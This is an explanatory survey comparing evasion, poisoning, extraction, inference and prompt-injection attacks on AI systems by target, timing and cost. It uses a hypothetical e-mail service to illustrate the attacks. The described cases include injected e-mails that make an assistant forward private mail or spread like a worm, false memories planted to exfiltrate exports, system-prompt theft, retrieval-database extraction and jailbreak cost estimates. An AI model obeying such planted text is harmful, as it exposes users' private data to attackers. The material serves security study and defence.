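# Five attacks on AI systems compared by target, timing and cost: prompt injection, evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference

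## What are the five attacks?

Machine learning builds software from examples, called training data, instead of from rules a programmer writes. During training, an algorithm works through the examples and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input, until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. A large language model has billions of weights. Deployment begins when the developer puts the finished model into use, usually through a website or a programming interface. A query is one input sent to the model and the output it returns.

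For more than two decades researchers have studied how an attacker can turn this process against the people who rely on it. Five kinds of attack account for much of that work:

- **Evasion** alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it.
- **Poisoning** corrupts the data or weights from which a developer builds a model, so that the finished model misbehaves.
- **Extraction** copies a model's abilities or parameters by querying it.
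- **Inference attacks** work out facts about a model's training data from the model's behaviour. (Engineers also use "inference" for the ordinary running of a trained model, which is a different matter.)
- **Prompt injection** gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions placed in text it reads.

Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference can be used against almost any model, but prompt injection requires one that takes instructions in language. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. Beyond its training, the only information it has for a given answer is its context, a single long stretch of text. The context often consists of a system prompt with standing instructions from the application's developer, a user message with the request, and retrieved text, such as documents, web pages or e-mails, that the software has fetched to help with the answer. An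 agent is a language model that can act through tools. Software around the model carries out the action it selects, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

### One e-mail service, five attacks

A hypothetical company runs an e-mail service with two models. The first is a spam filter, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories) that marks each incoming message as wanted or junk. The company retrains it every week on messages that customers have sorted by hand. The second is an assistant, a language model agent that reads a customer's inbox, searches old mail and sends replies. The company trained the assistant partly on customers' messages.

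In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input until the model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. Spammers do this daily. When a filter sends an advertisement to the junk folder, the spammer swaps some letters for lookalikes or moves the text into a picture, and tries again until a version gets through.

A poisoning attack corrupts what the spam filter learns at its next retraining. The attacker opens a thousand accounts, mails advertisements to them and marks each advertisement as wanted, so the filter learns from false labels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Around 2016, attackers sent millions of e-mails in several attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would pass. A subtler attacker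 would plant a backdoor, which makes the filter let through any message containing a chosen phrase but otherwise work normally.

Extraction might appeal to a competitor who wants the assistant without the expense of developing it. The competitor subscribes, sends many requests and trains its own model on the answers. A spammer can copy the filter in the same way, by sending test messages to a private account, recording how the filter classifies them and training a model on the results. The spammer can then practise evasion on the copy without being observed. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers got past the e-mail protection of the security company Proofpoint in roughly this way, by training a stand-in model and using what they learned from it against the real one.

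In an inference attack, someone might have a copy of a private letter and want to know whether it passed through the service. Models usually predict text from their training data somewhat better than comparable text they weren't trained on, so if the assistant predicts the letter unusually well, the letter was probably in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it is the most modest form of inference attack. A more ambitious attacker tries to get the assistant to reproduce a customer's message word for word.

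In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions for the assistant in content it will read, such as an e-mail to the customer, perhaps in white letters on a white background. When the customer asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the instructions enter the assistant's context, and it may act on them. Vassilev and colleagues describe this case, in which a model built into an e-mail program forwards the user's mail to an attacker's inbox. They also describe a worse one, in which the injected text makes the model send similar malicious messages to everyone in the contact list, so the attack spreads like a worm. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the model's input.

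### Access and security goals

How hard these attacks are depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to the input shifts the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" a little more broadly, for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. They call anything in between "gray-box", such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these use interfaces open to ordinary customers. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case. But outsiders can sometimes get white-box access, because some developers publish their models' weights. If the e-mail company had built its assistant on such a model, anyone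 could download the original and look for weaknesses.

The sender of an injected e-mail fits neither description well. This attacker may have no account with the service and may never see the assistant's output, which is less than black-box access normally allows. But the attacker can put text where the model will read it. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability "resource control" and distinguish it from control of training data, which the poisoner needs. In the e-mail service, an attacker needs only the customer's address to have resource control.

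Security engineers commonly classify the harm from an attack by which of three security goals it undermines. Integrity means that the system does what it is meant to do, availability means that users can reach it when they need it, and confidentiality means that its secrets stay secret. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) takes these goals, which predate the current worry about AI, from a general taxonomy of dependable computing by Avizienis and colleagues.

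Evasion and most poisoning are mainly attacks on integrity, but enough bad data can also damage availability by making a spam filter useless to everyone. Extraction and inference attacks breach confidentiality. Prompt injection can damage all three. An injected instruction can breach confidentiality by making an assistant forward private mail, or damage integrity by making it give a false summary. It can also damage availability by making the assistant carry out a long, pointless task while a customer waits for an answer.

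### Where the grouping comes from

Four of the five attacks come out of research on classifiers and other conventional models. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to 2004, when two teams showed that altered messages could fool the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. Poisoning attacks followed in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion, for neural networks as well as simpler models, and research on the subject grew quickly afterwards. One of the groups, Biggio and colleagues, also helped establish the terminology. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, they distinguished evasion,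 which happens when a model is in use, from poisoning, which happens during training.

Extraction and inference, the attacks on secrets, developed separately from the other three. Membership inference began with genome statistics, when Homer and colleagues showed that published totals could reveal whether a person's DNA was in the sample. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the first model thefts in 2016, on commercial services that sold predictions by the query.

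IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an open-source library for defending models and testing them against attack, is organised around four of the five attacks: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. Extraction and inference were added later, and IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox one year later with v1.4* presents them as new.

Prompt injection came from outside this tradition. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, was supposed to translate a text but instead followed a command in it. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the trick in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), after SQL injection, a classic flaw in programs that use databases. Such a program pastes a user's input into a database command, and if the input contains another command, the database runs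 that too. Applications built on GPT-3 pasted their instructions and the user's text together in the same way.

Sending the command and the data separately is a good remedy for databases. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but said in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their architecture at the time. Vassilev and colleagues also attribute the flaw to the way a language model receives data and instructions through one channel.

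The flaw was known slightly before it was named. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, four months before Goodside's post.

### The NIST taxonomy and its rivals

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 is an attempt to give a sprawling field one language. Its authors counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024 alone. They classify each attack along five dimensions:

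1. **The type of system.** Predictive AI, such as the spam filter, or generative AI, such as the assistant.
2. **The stage of the life cycle.** Mainly whether the attack comes during training or after deployment.
3. **The attacker's goals.** To break availability, integrity or privacy. For generative systems there is a fourth, misuse, which means getting round restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's output. A jailbreak, a user's own input that gets a model to break its developer's rules, belongs here.
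4. **The attacker's capabilities and access.** Control of training data, of the model, of its source code or of the resources it reads, for example, or simply the ability to send queries.
5. **The attacker's knowledge.** The scale from white-box to black-box.

Vassilev and colleagues do not include cost among the five dimensions they use to classify attacks. Capabilities and knowledge come closest, since they describe what an attacker must have, without covering the money or effort needed to get it. For example, "training data control" covers both a customer who marks a few advertisements as wanted and an intruder who breaks into the company's data store, though their costs are very different. They occasionally make judgements that bear on cost, such as calling poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process, but they do not estimate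 its cost or rank the attacks by effort.

Vassilev and colleagues classify extraction as a privacy attack, where conventional security would say "confidentiality". They explain that their field has tended to use "privacy" for both the model's secrets and those in its training data. It is better to separate the two when comparing costs, because the attacker wants different things and different people are harmed. A competitor who copies the assistant harms the e-mail company, while an inference attack exposes the company's customers.

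Prompt injection is even harder to place, and the taxonomy's index lists it under all four goals. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) criticises the taxonomy mainly for this kind of repetition. It points out that the NIST scheme gives direct model poisoning three separate identifiers, depending on the system and the goal, and that two other entries describe identical attacks from different angles. Its own list sorts attacks by technique alone and records the effects separately. That suits a comparison of costs better, because an attacker spends resources on a technique and may then use it for several purposes.

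Their paper extends a list from Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body set up in February 2024. The first edition had eleven types of attack. The second, Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), draws on 64 further papers from the leading security conferences of 2025. It has twelve types, arranged by the part of the system the attacker mainly works on.

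| Attack surface | Types in the Japanese list | Nearest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model poisoning, data poisoning | Poisoning |
| Model | Code injection, post-training model manipulation, side-channel attacks | None |
| Input | Evasion, energy-latency attacks, prompt injection, knowledge poisoning | Evasion, prompt injection |
| Output | Model extraction, training and reference information gathering, prompt stealing | Extraction, inference attacks |

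Several entries without a counterpart are closer to ordinary hacking. Code injection hides a program inside a model file, and a side-channel attack exploits the hardware or memory a model runs on. Energy-latency attacks use inputs designed to waste computing power. Knowledge poisoning, new in the second edition, plants material in the store of documents a system retrieves text from, so it shares features of both poisoning and prompt injection.

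The Japan AI Safety Institute also notes what each attack in the literature assumed about the attacker. Extraction assumes "massive queries to the model", and data poisoning always includes the injection of training data. For evasion, the assumptions range from a single input to knowledge of the model's internals. They also vary for prompt injection, but many require only that the attacker can type into the model or plant something it will consult. These assumptions again describe access, which suggests an order of difficulty but doesn't measure it.

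Other papers classify attacks differently. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) repeats an older division into causative attacks, which influence the model directly, and exploratory attacks, which work on the data the model evaluates. It also groups extraction and membership inference together as "oracle attacks", because in both the attacker queries a trained model. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) covers only attacks through the input of a deployed language model. Its classes are jailbreaking, prompt injection, information disclosure, service disruption and decoding manipulation. It excludes 414 types of training-phase attack that its literature search also found.

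Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, start from poisoning, evasion, extraction and inference, then regroup attacks by direction. Poisoning runs from data to model, membership inference from model to data, and extraction from one model to another. They chose this arrangement to show how attacks affect each other. Poisoning can make a model leak more about who was in its training data, and a successful extraction can provide the means for evasion, as it did for the researchers who tested Proofpoint. But a backdoor in a model can make later extraction less effective. The effort one attack requires may therefore depend on whether somebody has already carried out another.

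## What does each attack target, and when does it act?

Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage and the other four attacks in the deployment stage. That division is too coarse for comparing costs. A disguised advertisement (evasion) and an instruction hidden on a web page (prompt injection) both reach a finished model, but the advertisement has to get past the spam filter when it is sent, while the instruction can sit on the page for months until an agent reads it.

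The table describes the typical form of each attack.

| Attack | Component attacked | Asset harmed | Access needed | When the attacker acts | When the harm lands | How long it lasts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | One input to a finished model | A correct decision | Control of the input, plus queries or weights for finding a version that works | After deployment | At once | One decision per altered input | Correct the decision; change the model or its defences to stop repeats |
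| Poisoning | Training data or weights | The model's reliability | A way into the data or weights | Before or during training | After deployment; for a backdoor, when the trigger appears | As long as the model is in use | Remove the bad data and retrain, or return to a clean version |
| Extraction | The model's outputs | The owner's investment | Queries | After deployment, over many queries | Once the copy is good enough to use | As long as the copy exists | None for the copy; the owner can only cut off access |
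| Inference attack | The model's outputs | The privacy of people in the training data | Queries, often plus similar data | After deployment, usually over many queries | When the attacker learns the fact | Permanently | None for the leak; removing the record and retraining protects against later attackers |
| Prompt injection | The context | Whatever the model can read or do | A place to put text the model will read | Any time before the model reads it | When the model follows the instruction | One session, or longer if the text reaches a memory | Delete the planted text, clean the memory, undo the actions |

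### Preparation, delivery and effect

The timing of an attack can refer to its preparation, its delivery or its effect, meaning the harm it causes. Preparation is the attacker's earlier work, such as writing hidden instructions or searching for an altered image that fools the model. In delivery, the attacker puts the material where the system will pick it up or, in extraction and inference, sends the queries.

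An attack's delivery and its effect can be months apart. Suppose a poisoner posts bad records online in January. A developer collects them in March and trains on them in May, and the backdoor's trigger first appears in an input in November. The effect comes ten months after delivery, and the poisoner may have done nothing in between. In evasion, delivery and effect are almost simultaneous, and the attacker spends most of the time preparing.

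Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found delays between delivery and effect throughout the literature on agents. They identified 284 distinct attacks in 98 sources and recorded where the attacker's material enters the system and what sets it off. Of 57 prompt injections, 52 took effect when the model processed the attacker's text. Of 34 attacks on memories and retrieval databases, 31 took effect only when the system later recalled the planted text. All 19 backdoors took effect only when triggered, though Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a matter of definition. Their counts cover published attacks and don't measure how often criminals use each kind, but they suggest that a defender who tests a system in a single exchange will miss many attacks.

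### The five attacks in turn

**Evasion** acts on one decision. The spammer's altered message gets through, but the filter's weights don't change, and it sorts the next message as usual. An attacker without the weights or a copy of the model may have to send many trial versions, which the owner may notice. Once an alteration works, the attacker can reuse it until the owner responds. Correcting the wrong decision doesn't remove the weakness from the model.

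**Poisoning** corrupts a model's training data or weights. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or changes training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the weights directly. Model poisoning is most common in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send in their updates, and in the supply chain, where a developer takes a model from a supplier who has tampered with it.

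In a backdoor attack, the attacker has to plant a behaviour through the training data and later give the finished model an input containing the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the finished model's inputs. The second step may be trivial if anyone can send the model an input, as with a spam filter. It is harder if the model is used inside a company and reads only internal records.

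**Extraction** and **inference attacks** leave the victim's model unchanged, so the only trace may be in the record of queries. Both tend to take many queries. Somebody copying a model gains little from one answer, but a large collection may be enough to train a usable substitute. This gives the owner time to react, and limiting the rate of queries gives them more. *Input threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries, which would take about seven days at one query a minute.

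Victims of extraction and inference attacks cannot take back what the attacker has obtained. The owner of an extracted model can close the attacker's account, but the attacker still has the copy. The victims of inference are the people in the training data, who may not know that the model exists.

**Prompt injection** works through the context, so the harm depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do. A hijacked chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer. A hijacked e-mail assistant may forward private messages within seconds, and nobody can unsend them. For agents, OWASP recommends containment in the surrounding infrastructure, for example by withdrawing credentials and isolating the session, so that the operator can stop an agent even if it ignores instructions. The operator then removes the harmful material and restores the agent to a known good configuration.

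### Weights, context and memory

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) divide attacks into transient ones, which end with the interaction or session, and persistent ones, which affect the model's later behaviour. They class poisoning and backdoors as persistent, and prompt injection, jailbreaks and membership inference as transient. This division works well for a chatbot that starts every conversation with an empty context, but less well for an agent that keeps notes.

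Poisoned behaviour in the weights is the hardest to remove. Training spreads the influence of each example over a huge number of weights, so the developer has no single entry to delete. The dependable remedies are to retrain without the bad data or to go back to a version from before the attack, and both require the developer to know when the poisoning began. Fine-tuning, a shorter extra round of training, takes less compute than full retraining, but Truong-Le and colleagues rate fine-tuning on clean data as only limited protection against BadAgent, an attack that plants a backdoor in an agent.

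An injection in the context disappears when the session ends. But if it came from a planted e-mail that is still in the inbox, the assistant may read it again in a later session, so the user also has to delete the e-mail.

Memory comes between the two. Many agents save notes about the user or about earlier tasks in a store outside the model, and the software copies relevant notes into the context of later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that an ordinary injection has to be in the context every time it is to work, while a poisoned memory needs only one successful write. They identify four ways for such a write to happen:

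- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The agent applies a standing policy, such as saving whatever looks important.
- The software summarises a long session to save space, and the attacker's text survives in the summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, with the attacker's step included.

Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the attacker's content is in the store. Across two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, the average success rate was 50.46%. Their attacker had no privileged access, didn't know which model the agent used and could only place content in things the agent would read.

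*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) splits an attack that plants a false memory into three stages. The system must write the memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and then act on it, and the attack succeeds only if all three happen. One example is a false memory that the user wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. Acting on it would send the attacker a copy of every later export.

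Pulipaka and colleagues tested writing on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, using realistic material such as news articles, legal filings and code. The rate at which models stored the false memories reached 99.8% on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 meant to change an agent's actions. The researchers also measured all three stages together, in a set-up where a separate program managed the memory. The attacker got the intended result in 41.0% to 73.9% of the tests of conversational behaviour. These end-to-end figures are a better guide to the danger because a stored false memory has no effect unless the software retrieves it.

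Deleting a false memory is far easier than retraining a model, but operators must find it first. Dash and colleagues note that current agents cannot robustly track where a stored entry came from. OWASP therefore advises operators to log the source, writer and time of every memory write. A malicious procedure poses a further problem in agents that revise their own reusable procedures. Such an agent takes each error-free run as confirmation that the procedure is sound, and later steps may come to depend on it.

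Researchers have put much more work into preventing these attacks than into recovering from them. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues found in the literature, 247 were preventive. Only 14 dealt with repairing a compromised system, and two dealt with wider recovery, such as keeping audit trails and warning others affected.

### Borderline cases

#### Text planted in a retrieval database

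In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents from a database to help it answer a question. An attacker can plant text in that database, which the Japan AI Safety Institute calls knowledge poisoning. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), planting five malicious texts per question in a database of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number to one text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks.

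Both papers call this poisoning, although it leaves the model's weights and training data unchanged. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that "poisoning" is an insufficient term by itself, because the target may be pretraining data, a retrieval database, a memory or a tool description. Truong-Le and colleagues class an attack as memory or retrieval poisoning if it couldn't work without corrupting the stored content, and as prompt injection if the database is merely one route for instructions that could equally have arrived by e-mail. Even with written rules, their two coders chose the same class for only 78.62% of the 159 attacks on which they could be compared.

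For a comparison of costs, it makes more sense to ask what the attacker needs access to. Planting a document requires only a place to put text. The attack doesn't involve a training run, and deleting the document ends it. In these respects it resembles prompt injection, and if the document contains instructions, it is prompt injection. If the document contains only a false statement, such as the wrong limit for travel expenses, the model isn't following instructions, and a human reader would make the same mistake. That case fits the definition of neither prompt injection nor poisoning, though it costs the attacker about as much as prompt injection.

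#### Text planted in an agent's memory

Researchers also disagree about whether an attack on an agent's memory should be called poisoning or prompt injection. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, models the attack as an indirect prompt injection that the agent writes to memory and retrieves in later sessions. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) discusses MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. The author helps lead OWASP's work on "Memory & Context Poisoning", yet calls the flaw "persistent prompt injection".

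Dash and colleagues want to distinguish the two for a practical reason. Defences against prompt injection look for text that reads like a command. Some of the memory attacks they describe contain no command, only a plausible fact or a made-up record of a past task that the agent chooses to save, and existing defences miss these. Memory attacks are delivered in the same way as indirect injection, but their effect can last as long as a poisoned model's.

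#### An injection found by gradient search

In a gradient search, an attacker with white-box access keeps the changes to a text that make the desired answer more likely, as in crafting adversarial images. *Greedy Coordinate Gradient*, the best-known version for language models, produces strings that look like gibberish but make a model comply with a request. According to *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), such strings can also work on models whose weights the attacker has never seen, but attackers seldom use them in practice.

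If an attacker hides one of these strings in a web page and an agent obeys it, the attack is both evasion and prompt injection. The definitions overlap because evasion refers to what the attacker does to an input, and injection to what the model does in response. The difference matters mainly for preparation, since a gradient search takes computing power, technical skill and a model's weights, while a plainly worded instruction only has to be written.

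Some attacks on retrieval databases combine the two in another way. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes planted documents in which attackers changed individual words so that the text resembles likely search queries. The changed words fool the search model, as in evasion, and the rest of the document misleads the language model that reads it.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) uses "evasion" broadly enough to include prompt injection. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) defined evasion attacks as specially crafted inputs that shift a model's output, which clearly covers prompt injection. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) reports on later guidance that applies the term to language models. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* describes these attacks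 as malicious instructions hidden in websites, e-mails and code files. Anyone looking up the cost of "evasion" may therefore find figures for indirect prompt injection.

#### Jailbreaks

Researchers classify jailbreaks differently. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a review of how attackers can help each other, treats them as evasion because the user rewords a forbidden request until the model's safeguards fail to catch it. Wang and Luan group them with poisoning, as attacks that run from data to model. Villa and colleagues list them separately from prompt injection, partly because a jailbreaker is always the user, while an injection can also come from a third party.

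Direct prompt injection is the most accessible of the five attacks, since the attacker types the text and needs only an account. *MemPoison* (2026) contrasts jailbreaks, which affect only the current response, with planted memories, which an agent can retrieve repeatedly. Direct injection differs from other injections mainly in whom it harms. The user gets what they asked for, and the harm falls on the developer or on whoever suffers from the answer.

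#### Theft of a system prompt

A system prompt can be valuable, because it may contain months of a company's work on getting a model to behave well. Stealing one is a direct prompt injection with a confidential target, since the attacker gets the model to repeat text that is already in its context. Vassilev and colleagues index this as "prompt extraction", under privacy, next to but separate from the recovery of training data. It differs from model extraction because the attacker learns nothing about the weights, and from an inference attack because the prompt was never training data. After a theft, the company can rewrite the prompt and change any passwords in it, which should not have been there, but the attacker still has the old version.

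#### Copying a retrieval database through the prompt

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who tries to copy the documents in an application's database but can only send questions and read answers. Each query has three parts: an instruction to repeat the retrieved text, wording that gets round the model's refusals, and a passage that steers the search towards documents not yet copied. For that passage, the attack alternates between unrelated text, which may turn up a new area of the database, and variations on a document it already has, which tend to bring up similar ones.

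He and colleagues tried this on databases of company e-mails and medical consultations. They recovered 35% of the data from a system running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, where the earlier attacks they tested recovered nothing. They contrast their attack with membership inference, which can only confirm that a database contains a document the attacker already has in mind.

The attack combined an injection with a jailbreak to extract private documents from the model's context. It resembles an inference attack because it exposes private records over many queries. The distinction matters to the owner because removing a document from the database immediately stops it from leaking further through retrieval, whereas removing it from a model's training data means retraining.

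#### Poisoning that makes inference easier

Poisoning can make a model leak more about who was in its training data. Duddu and colleagues explain that the poisoner chooses bad records that make the model memorise other records more strongly. The poisoner acts before training, but the harm comes later, when somebody queries the finished model and learns whether a particular person's record was in the data. The operation combines poisoning with an inference attack, so it requires access to both the training data and the finished model. Poisoning usually makes a model less reliable, but here the model may seem to work perfectly well while it leaks this information.

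### Combined attacks

The person who poisons a model and the person who queries it can be different. Duddu and colleagues call it collusion when attackers coordinate so that one attack improves another, and they distinguish two forms. Either one attacker interferes with training to help a later one, or both attack the finished model and pass on what they learn. Duddu and colleagues used the conditions that each attack depends on to predict combinations that nobody had yet studied, and they confirmed five of them by experiment.

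In one of their examples, an attacker searching for an adversarial example sends many queries and normally discards every answer except the one that worked. Someone copying the same model could use the discarded answers as training data, so the first attacker could sell them, or the two could split the cost of the queries. Wang and Luan mention a combination that a single attacker can use to recover training data. The attacker has the model generate a large amount of text, then uses membership inference to test which passages the model probably saw in training.

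*Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much one attack can add to another. The study combined evasion with three inference attacks on image classifiers: membership inference, attribute inference (working out a sensitive trait of one record) and property inference (estimating how common a trait is in the whole training set). The results below are for ResNet18, a fairly small neural network, trained on a standard collection of small pictures.

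| Main attack | Supporting attack | Accuracy alone | Accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Property inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Membership inference, with data similar to the training set | Evasion | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Property inference | Evasion | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Membership inference, with part of the training set | Property inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

One attack can help another before, during or after the main attack. In preparing for attribute inference, an attacker who knows how common the trait is can build a balanced set of examples. Evasion helps while the main attack is running, when the attacker measures how much noise it takes to change the model's answer, which differs between pictures that were in the training set and pictures that weren't. In the last combination, property inference only adjusts the results of a finished membership attack, and it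 adds less than four percentage points.

An attacker must already be well equipped to achieve these gains. The attribute attack needs the model's weights, and all three inference attacks need a suitable extra dataset. Liu and colleagues left out poisoning because their attacker has no part in training. They also left out extraction, reasoning that stealing a model in effect turns black-box access into white-box access. Stealing a model and then using that access for another attack may be the most useful combination for an attacker, as the Proofpoint case suggests.

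## How is the cost of an attack measured?

The cost of an attack is whatever the attacker has to spend, obtain or risk to carry it out. Researchers often report only the number of queries, which is easy to count. The table lists seven components of cost, with examples from the e-mail service.

| Component | Usual measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars | The competitor's subscription to the assistant |
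| Queries | Inputs sent to the model | Test messages sent through the spam filter |
| Computing | Arithmetic operations, or hours on a graphics processor | Training a copy of the filter |
| Skill | A grade such as low, medium or high | Computing an adversarial example |
| Access | What the attacker must know or control | Accounts whose labels feed the weekly retraining |
| Waiting time | Hours to months | The poisoner's wait for the next retraining |
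| Risk of being caught | Flagged queries, closed accounts | The spammer's accounts, if the company notices the testing |

The components overlap. Queries cost money and take time, for example, so anyone who adds up all seven will count some costs twice.

Queries also differ in how much computing they require. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of jailbreaking a model by the number of arithmetic operations each requires, including those on the attacker's own machines. Against a model with seven billion weights, fixed templates took about 23 trillion operations per request to succeed on half the requests. A gradient search took about 400 trillion, because each step tests 128 possible changes to the text. Anyone who knows the hardware can convert operations into hours, electricity or dollars.

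The skill an attack requires has no standard unit, but it can be graded. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi et al., 2025) grades 50 attacks on language models by sophistication. An attack is "low" if it takes a single step or little expertise, "medium" if it takes several steps but no specialised tools, and "high" if it needs specialised methods or deep knowledge of the model. These grades rank attacks but can't be added to a monetary total.

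In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out that queries the system flags as bad cost an attacker more than others, because they can get an account slowed down or suspended. They redesigned evasion attacks to send 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some versions needed far more queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) responds that unflagged queries also add to the cost of an attack, and that stealthy attacks can send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones.

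### Fixed and marginal cost

The fixed cost of an attack is the cost of building it, and the marginal cost is the cost of each additional attempt or victim. If an attack costs F to build and m for each victim, then attacking n victims costs F + nm in total, or F/n + m per victim. A spammer may need a week to find a disguise that works, but can then send it to a million people at almost no extra cost.

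Published figures often leave out part of the fixed cost. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that an attack using a list of ready-made jailbreaks would be counted as needing no computing, although somebody had to find them. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) includes the cost of the model that writes its injections, but not the cost of the other models that help prepare the attack or of the processor time for its training rounds.

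In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the fixed cost, in dollars, of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. The estimate is roughly the price of an attempt, times the number of candidates the attacker goes through, times the number of attempts per candidate. They also correct for near-duplicate candidates.

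Much of the cost comes from confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, which takes about a hundred attempts. An attacker can reduce this cost by first trying each candidate on eight requests and dropping it if fewer than half succeed. With this screening, finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $102, compared with $719 without it. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they give a lower bound of $14,200 per field for those models. These figures assume that the attacker already has the researchers' tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating the full cost of an attack from scratch.

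### Cost per success

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Let E be the expected number of attempts per success. The attacker makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is back at the start. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average. The chance of success within 20 attempts is 64%, and reaching a 95% chance takes 59.

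Most attackers give up on a target at some point. Now let p be the share of targets that the attacker breaks, c_s the mean spending on a broken target and c_f the mean spending on an unbroken one. The attacker goes through 1/p targets for each success. One of them breaks, and the other 1/p − 1, or (1 − p)/p, do not. The expected spending per success is therefore

c_s + ((1 − p)/p) c_f.

The formula is older than its use for language models. *COCO* (2016), a guide to measuring the performance of optimisation programs, uses it for those that restart after a failure, and shows that it equals total spending divided by the number of successes. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the same quantity for jailbreaks by dividing mean spending per target by the success rate.

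In an invented example, an attacker tries to hijack 100 e-mail assistants, at 10 cents an attempt and with a limit of 50 attempts on each. The attacker hijacks 20 of them, after ten attempts on average, and fails with the other 80. So p = 0.2, c_s = $1 and c_f = $5, and each success costs $1 + 4 × $5 = $21. This matches the total spending of $20 on the hijacked assistants and $400 on the rest, or $420 for 20 successes. If the attack also cost $2,000 to develop, each success costs $121. With 2,000 successes at the same rate, development would add only $1 to the cost of each.

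Averaging only over successful attacks would put the cost at $1 and leave out 95% of the running costs. Research on evasion has often reported costs this way. *Square Attack* (2019), an attack on image classifiers, averaged queries only over successful attacks and reported the failure rate separately. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) did the same at first, then added results that counted each failure as 10,000 queries.

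Two recent papers on jailbreaks, *Fair ASR* (2026) and *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), count every failed attack as using the full budget. Their averages are per target, so they must be divided by the success rate to give the cost per success. In the example, the average is 42 attempts per target and 210 per success.

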